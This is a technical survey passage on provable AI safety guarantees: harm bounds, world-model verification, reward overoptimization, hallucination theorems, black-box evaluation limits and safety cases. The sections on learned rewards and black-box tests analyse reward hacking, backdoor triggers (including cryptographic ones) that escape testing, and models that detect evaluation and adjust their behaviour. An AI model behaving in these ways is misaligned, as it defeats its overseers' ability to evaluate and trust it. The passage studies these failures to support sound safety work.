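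In reply to the objection about approximation, they say that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and that before then the system should use safety margins and abstain when it is uncertain. On safety, they reply that a poor approximation doesn't by itself give the predictor a reason to steer the world. But the theorem doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures safety by the exact posterior, which may miss a hazard. More computation brings the predictor closer to that posterior, but only better data or a better prior can correct it. A buyer who wants a limit on harm from all causes would need a separate argument for these mistakes.

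### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI in 2024. Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on harm bounds, summarize it as three parts: a world model that describes what can happen, a safety specification that describes which states are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. They consider it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

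Once a model and specification exist, a proof that a system meets the specification can establish that the risk is exactly zero in the model, without any training examples. But proving that a program approves a case only when features 3 and 8 are "yes" and feature 15 is "no" does not establish that the sensor for feature 8 works.

The total variation bound shows how errors in the model add up. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's prediction differs from reality by at most η in total variation distance. Then over T steps,

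real risk ≤ risk in the model + T · η

A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes 864,000 in a day. For the model's errors to add at most one in a thousand to the daily risk, its error at each step has to be at most about one in a billion. The usual objection to formal verification of physical systems is that people, weather and worn parts don't follow equations nearly that closely, and that no proof can show that the model includes every relevant cause.

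One reply is that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it is conservative enough. For example, engineers may need to know only a robot arm's length and that it is bolted to the floor to show that the arm cannot hit anyone behind a fence. The proof then applies to any software that controls the arm, as long as the bolts hold. This works well for harms with a simple physical limit, but it is much harder to identify a comparable limit for an AI system that writes software or gives medical advice.

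Another reply is to replace the single world model with a weighted list of theories, as in the harm bounds. The verifier no longer depends on one model being right, but the true theory must still be on the list with nonzero prior weight.

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that works with checked proofs, and accepts that any proof of safety depends on a world model. It notes that verifying a symbolic proof is easier than finding one and that conventional software can do it reliably, so the AI system that writes the proof need not be trusted. But a proof checker cannot detect a cause that is missing from the world model.

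### Low reward error and high regret

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The trained model's way of choosing answers is called its policy, and the policy's regret is the gap between its average true reward and the best attainable average.

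A reward model with almost zero error does not guarantee almost zero regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that even if the reward model is accurate on average, optimization can concentrate on answers whose reward the model overestimates. The deployment distribution depends on the policy, so training itself causes the distribution shift.

Suppose half of a base model's ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.4 and half have 0.6, and the reward model scores them all correctly. One answer in 10,000 is faulty, with a true reward of 0 but a predicted reward of 1. The reward model's average error is only 0.0001, but a policy that always picks the answer with the highest predicted reward gives only faulty answers, so its true reward is 0.

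Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty, β times the relative entropy between the new policy and the base model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting shift as an exponential re-weighting. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the base model) · e^(predicted reward / β)

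In the example, a modest change in β determines whether training helps or does harm.

| Policy | Share of faulty answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| β = 0.1 | 1% | 0.57 |
| β = 0.05 | 37% | 0.38 |
| β = 0.025 | 99.9% | 0.0003 |

The predicted reward rises in every row, so the reward model's own scores give no warning.

The same thing can happen without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. The example system returns a faulty answer 0.1% of the time with N = 10, but 63% of the time with N = 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, however much computation is used, the best attainable reward depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on how well the base model covers good answers. It also gives a more cautious selection method that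 allows for the reward model's uncertainty and doesn't get worse as computation increases.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the process can miss the best policy even with unlimited data if the class of reward models doesn't contain the true reward. The reward model that best approximates the true reward on the base model's answers may not be the best one for the new policy's answers, just as the best cut-off changed with the distribution in the earlier example.

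Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give conditions under which optimization does help. They require the predicted and true rewards to have a positive correlation r under the base policy. They call it reward hacking when optimizing the predicted reward lowers the true reward below the base policy's. In the table, this happens at β = 0.05, although r is 0.995.

Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence χ² between the new policy and the base policy. For a single choice of answer, a bound of this kind follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and write the predicted reward as r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so

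true gain ≥ (predicted gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

In the example with β = 0.1, this guarantees an improvement of at least 0.068, and the actual improvement is 0.071. With β = 0.05, the guaranteed improvement is negative.

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there. In one of their test environments, self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy that optimizes speed makes commutes longer. Penalizing differences in visit frequency improved the true reward in all their environments, which also covered epidemics, blood sugar control and a language model. However, using the bound requires knowing r, and finding r requires measurements of the true reward.

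### Hallucinations on infinitely many inputs

A language model hallucinates when it produces false or unfounded content. Earlier work proved that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, and journalists have reported this as a permanent defect. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of that result and shows that the probability of a hallucination can still tend to zero.

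Some proposed guarantees treat a language model as a program that returns one text for each input. For each input, some outputs are acceptable, and any other output counts as a hallucination. The risk is therefore the probability of a hallucination on an input drawn from P, the distribution of users' inputs.

The impossibility proof lists all programs and all inputs in order. It defines the correct answer to the first input to differ from the first program's output, the correct answer to the second input to differ from the outputs of the first two programs, and so on. The hundredth program is then wrong on the hundredth input and on every later one. No training method can avoid this, because every language model is on the list. The proof allows only one acceptable answer per input, so it doesn't cover a definition under which "I don't know" is always acceptable and a program that always says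 it never hallucinates.

The positive theorem assumes that the training inputs are i.i.d. draws from the distribution of users' inputs and that every training answer is acceptable. Under these assumptions, there is a training method whose hallucination probability tends to zero as the number of examples grows, whatever the distribution and the set of acceptable answers. With a known limit on how often long inputs occur, the number of examples needed to reach a given probability can also be calculated in advance.

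The method in the proof is the Memorize learner, with an empty text as its default answer. If fewer than a share ε/2 of inputs are longer than n characters, and the alphabet has A characters, the proof needs about

(2 · A^(n+1) / ε) · ln(A^(n+1) / δ)

examples. With 27 characters, inputs of at most 20 characters and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 10^34. Suzuki and colleagues also prove, using a no-free-lunch theorem, that no training method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, and that no sample size works for all distributions if nothing is known about input lengths.

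The two theorems don't conflict, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose a model is wrong on every input longer than 20 characters and right on all others. It is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but if only one user in a thousand writes an input that long, its hallucination probability is at most 0.1%.

Suzuki and colleagues aim to show that the impossibility proof cannot explain the hallucinations people see in practice, and that the data or the algorithm must be responsible. They don't propose that anyone collect 10^34 examples, and they conclude that a theorem with realistic sample sizes would have to use properties of natural language. Their theorem supports this limited conclusion, but not a vendor's claim that hallucinations will disappear with more data. It also doesn't cover distribution shift. If users ask questions that never occur under P, the memorizing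 learner returns an empty text for all of them.

### Tests that a model can recognize

The 3/n limit from a black-box test of a finished model applies to deployment if the test cases are drawn independently from the deployment distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines models that behave safely except on trigger inputs that are rare in testing but common in use.

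Let a be the share of test cases that contain a trigger, b the share of deployment cases that do, and L the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others. For any way of estimating the deployment risk from m random test cases, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(b · L / 4) · (1 − a)^m

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on inputs containing a trigger. With probability (1 − a)^m, no trigger appears in testing, and both models produce the same test records. Their deployment risks differ by at least b · L, so any estimate based on those records must be wrong by at least b · L / 2 for at least one of the models.

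This formula applies to the earlier example of a rare group. If a trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test cases but in 30% of deployment cases, then with 26,578 tests and L = 1, the expected error is at least about 6 percentage points. As with the 3/n limit, a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger requires about 3/a tests, which is about 300,000 here.

Letting the tester choose each question based on earlier answers doesn't always help. Srivastava constructs triggers with no visible pattern, so that every question has the same small chance of hitting one. In a second, cryptographic construction, the model reacts only to inputs that contain a matching pair of codes, and the deployment environment has a secret key for producing such pairs. No feasible test can distinguish this unsafe model from the safe one, even if every deployment input is a trigger. The result requires that the tester cannot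 compute matching codes independently.

These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't show that ordinary trained models behave this way. Access to a model's internals can help, but his positive result for such access also assumes samples from deployment and a detector with known error rates.

A model that recognizes tests is a special case with a = 0. The factor (1 − a)^m is then 1 for every m, so the lower limit stays at b · L / 4 however many tests are run. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that some models can already detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. How often this happens, and whether the adjustment hides anything dangerous, depends on the model and the test. But once a model can distinguish tests from real use, test cases are not draws from Q, even if their subject matter is the same.

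Developers can avoid part of this problem by sampling real use. If they review 3,000 randomly chosen deployment cases and find no failures, the 3/n limit gives a failure rate of at most 0.1% for that period, with 95% confidence. The model cannot behave differently in the audited cases, because developers choose them after it has answered. The audit requires reviewers who can recognize a failure, and its evidence comes too late to prevent the first one.

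### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine a proof about one component, test results for another and monitoring in deployment. *AI and World Models* distinguishes two ways to organize a safety case. With a run-time guardrail, the system in effect makes a new safety case every time it runs. With a build-time guardrail, engineers check the proofs before anyone uses the system.

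If a safety case depends on four claims, each false with probability at most 1%, then by the union bound the chance that at least one is false is at most 4%. This calculation requires a justified probability bound for every claim. If a harm bound has δ = 0.01 but nobody knows whether the true theory was on the list, the 1% does not cover the possibility that it was missing. A safety case should state that assumption separately and name an observation that would count against it, such as a harm that had negligible probability under every theory on the shortlist.

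The table sets out the results in this section. For reward learning, it describes the conditions under which optimization provably helps.

| Result | What is zero or small | Examples | Computation | Data process | Under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm bound, i.i.d. data | No underestimate of harm after N observations | N is finite but unknown | Exact posterior | i.i.d.; true theory on the list; no two theories alike | Covers new situations only if the true theory still holds |
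| Harm bound, any data | Chance δ of ever underestimating harm | None for validity; many for usefulness | Posterior and shortlist | True theory on the list, with enough prior weight | Covered if the true theory describes the change |
| Scientist AI predictor | Chance that training yields a dangerous predictor | No finite number for accuracy | Approximate posterior | No reward for consequences; neutral data and prior | Safety relative to the posterior, which may miss new hazards |
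| Guaranteed safe AI | Risk in the world model, possibly zero | None for the proof; unknown for the model | Finding a proof is hard, checking it is easier | World model accurate or cautious enough | Fails if the model leaves out the change |
| Learned reward with a penalty | Guaranteed gain over the base policy | Enough to measure r | Policy training and an estimate of χ² | Predicted and true rewards correlated under the base policy | Optimization causes the shift; the bound weakens as χ² grows |
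| Hallucination theorem | Hallucination probability tends to zero | Exponential in input length | Storing and looking up answers | i.i.d. inputs, acceptable answers | No guarantee for unseen inputs |
| Limit on black-box tests | Nothing; the error of a risk estimate has a lower limit | About 3/a for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger | Can be infeasible with cryptographic triggers | Test cases drawn at random | The shift is the reason for the limit |
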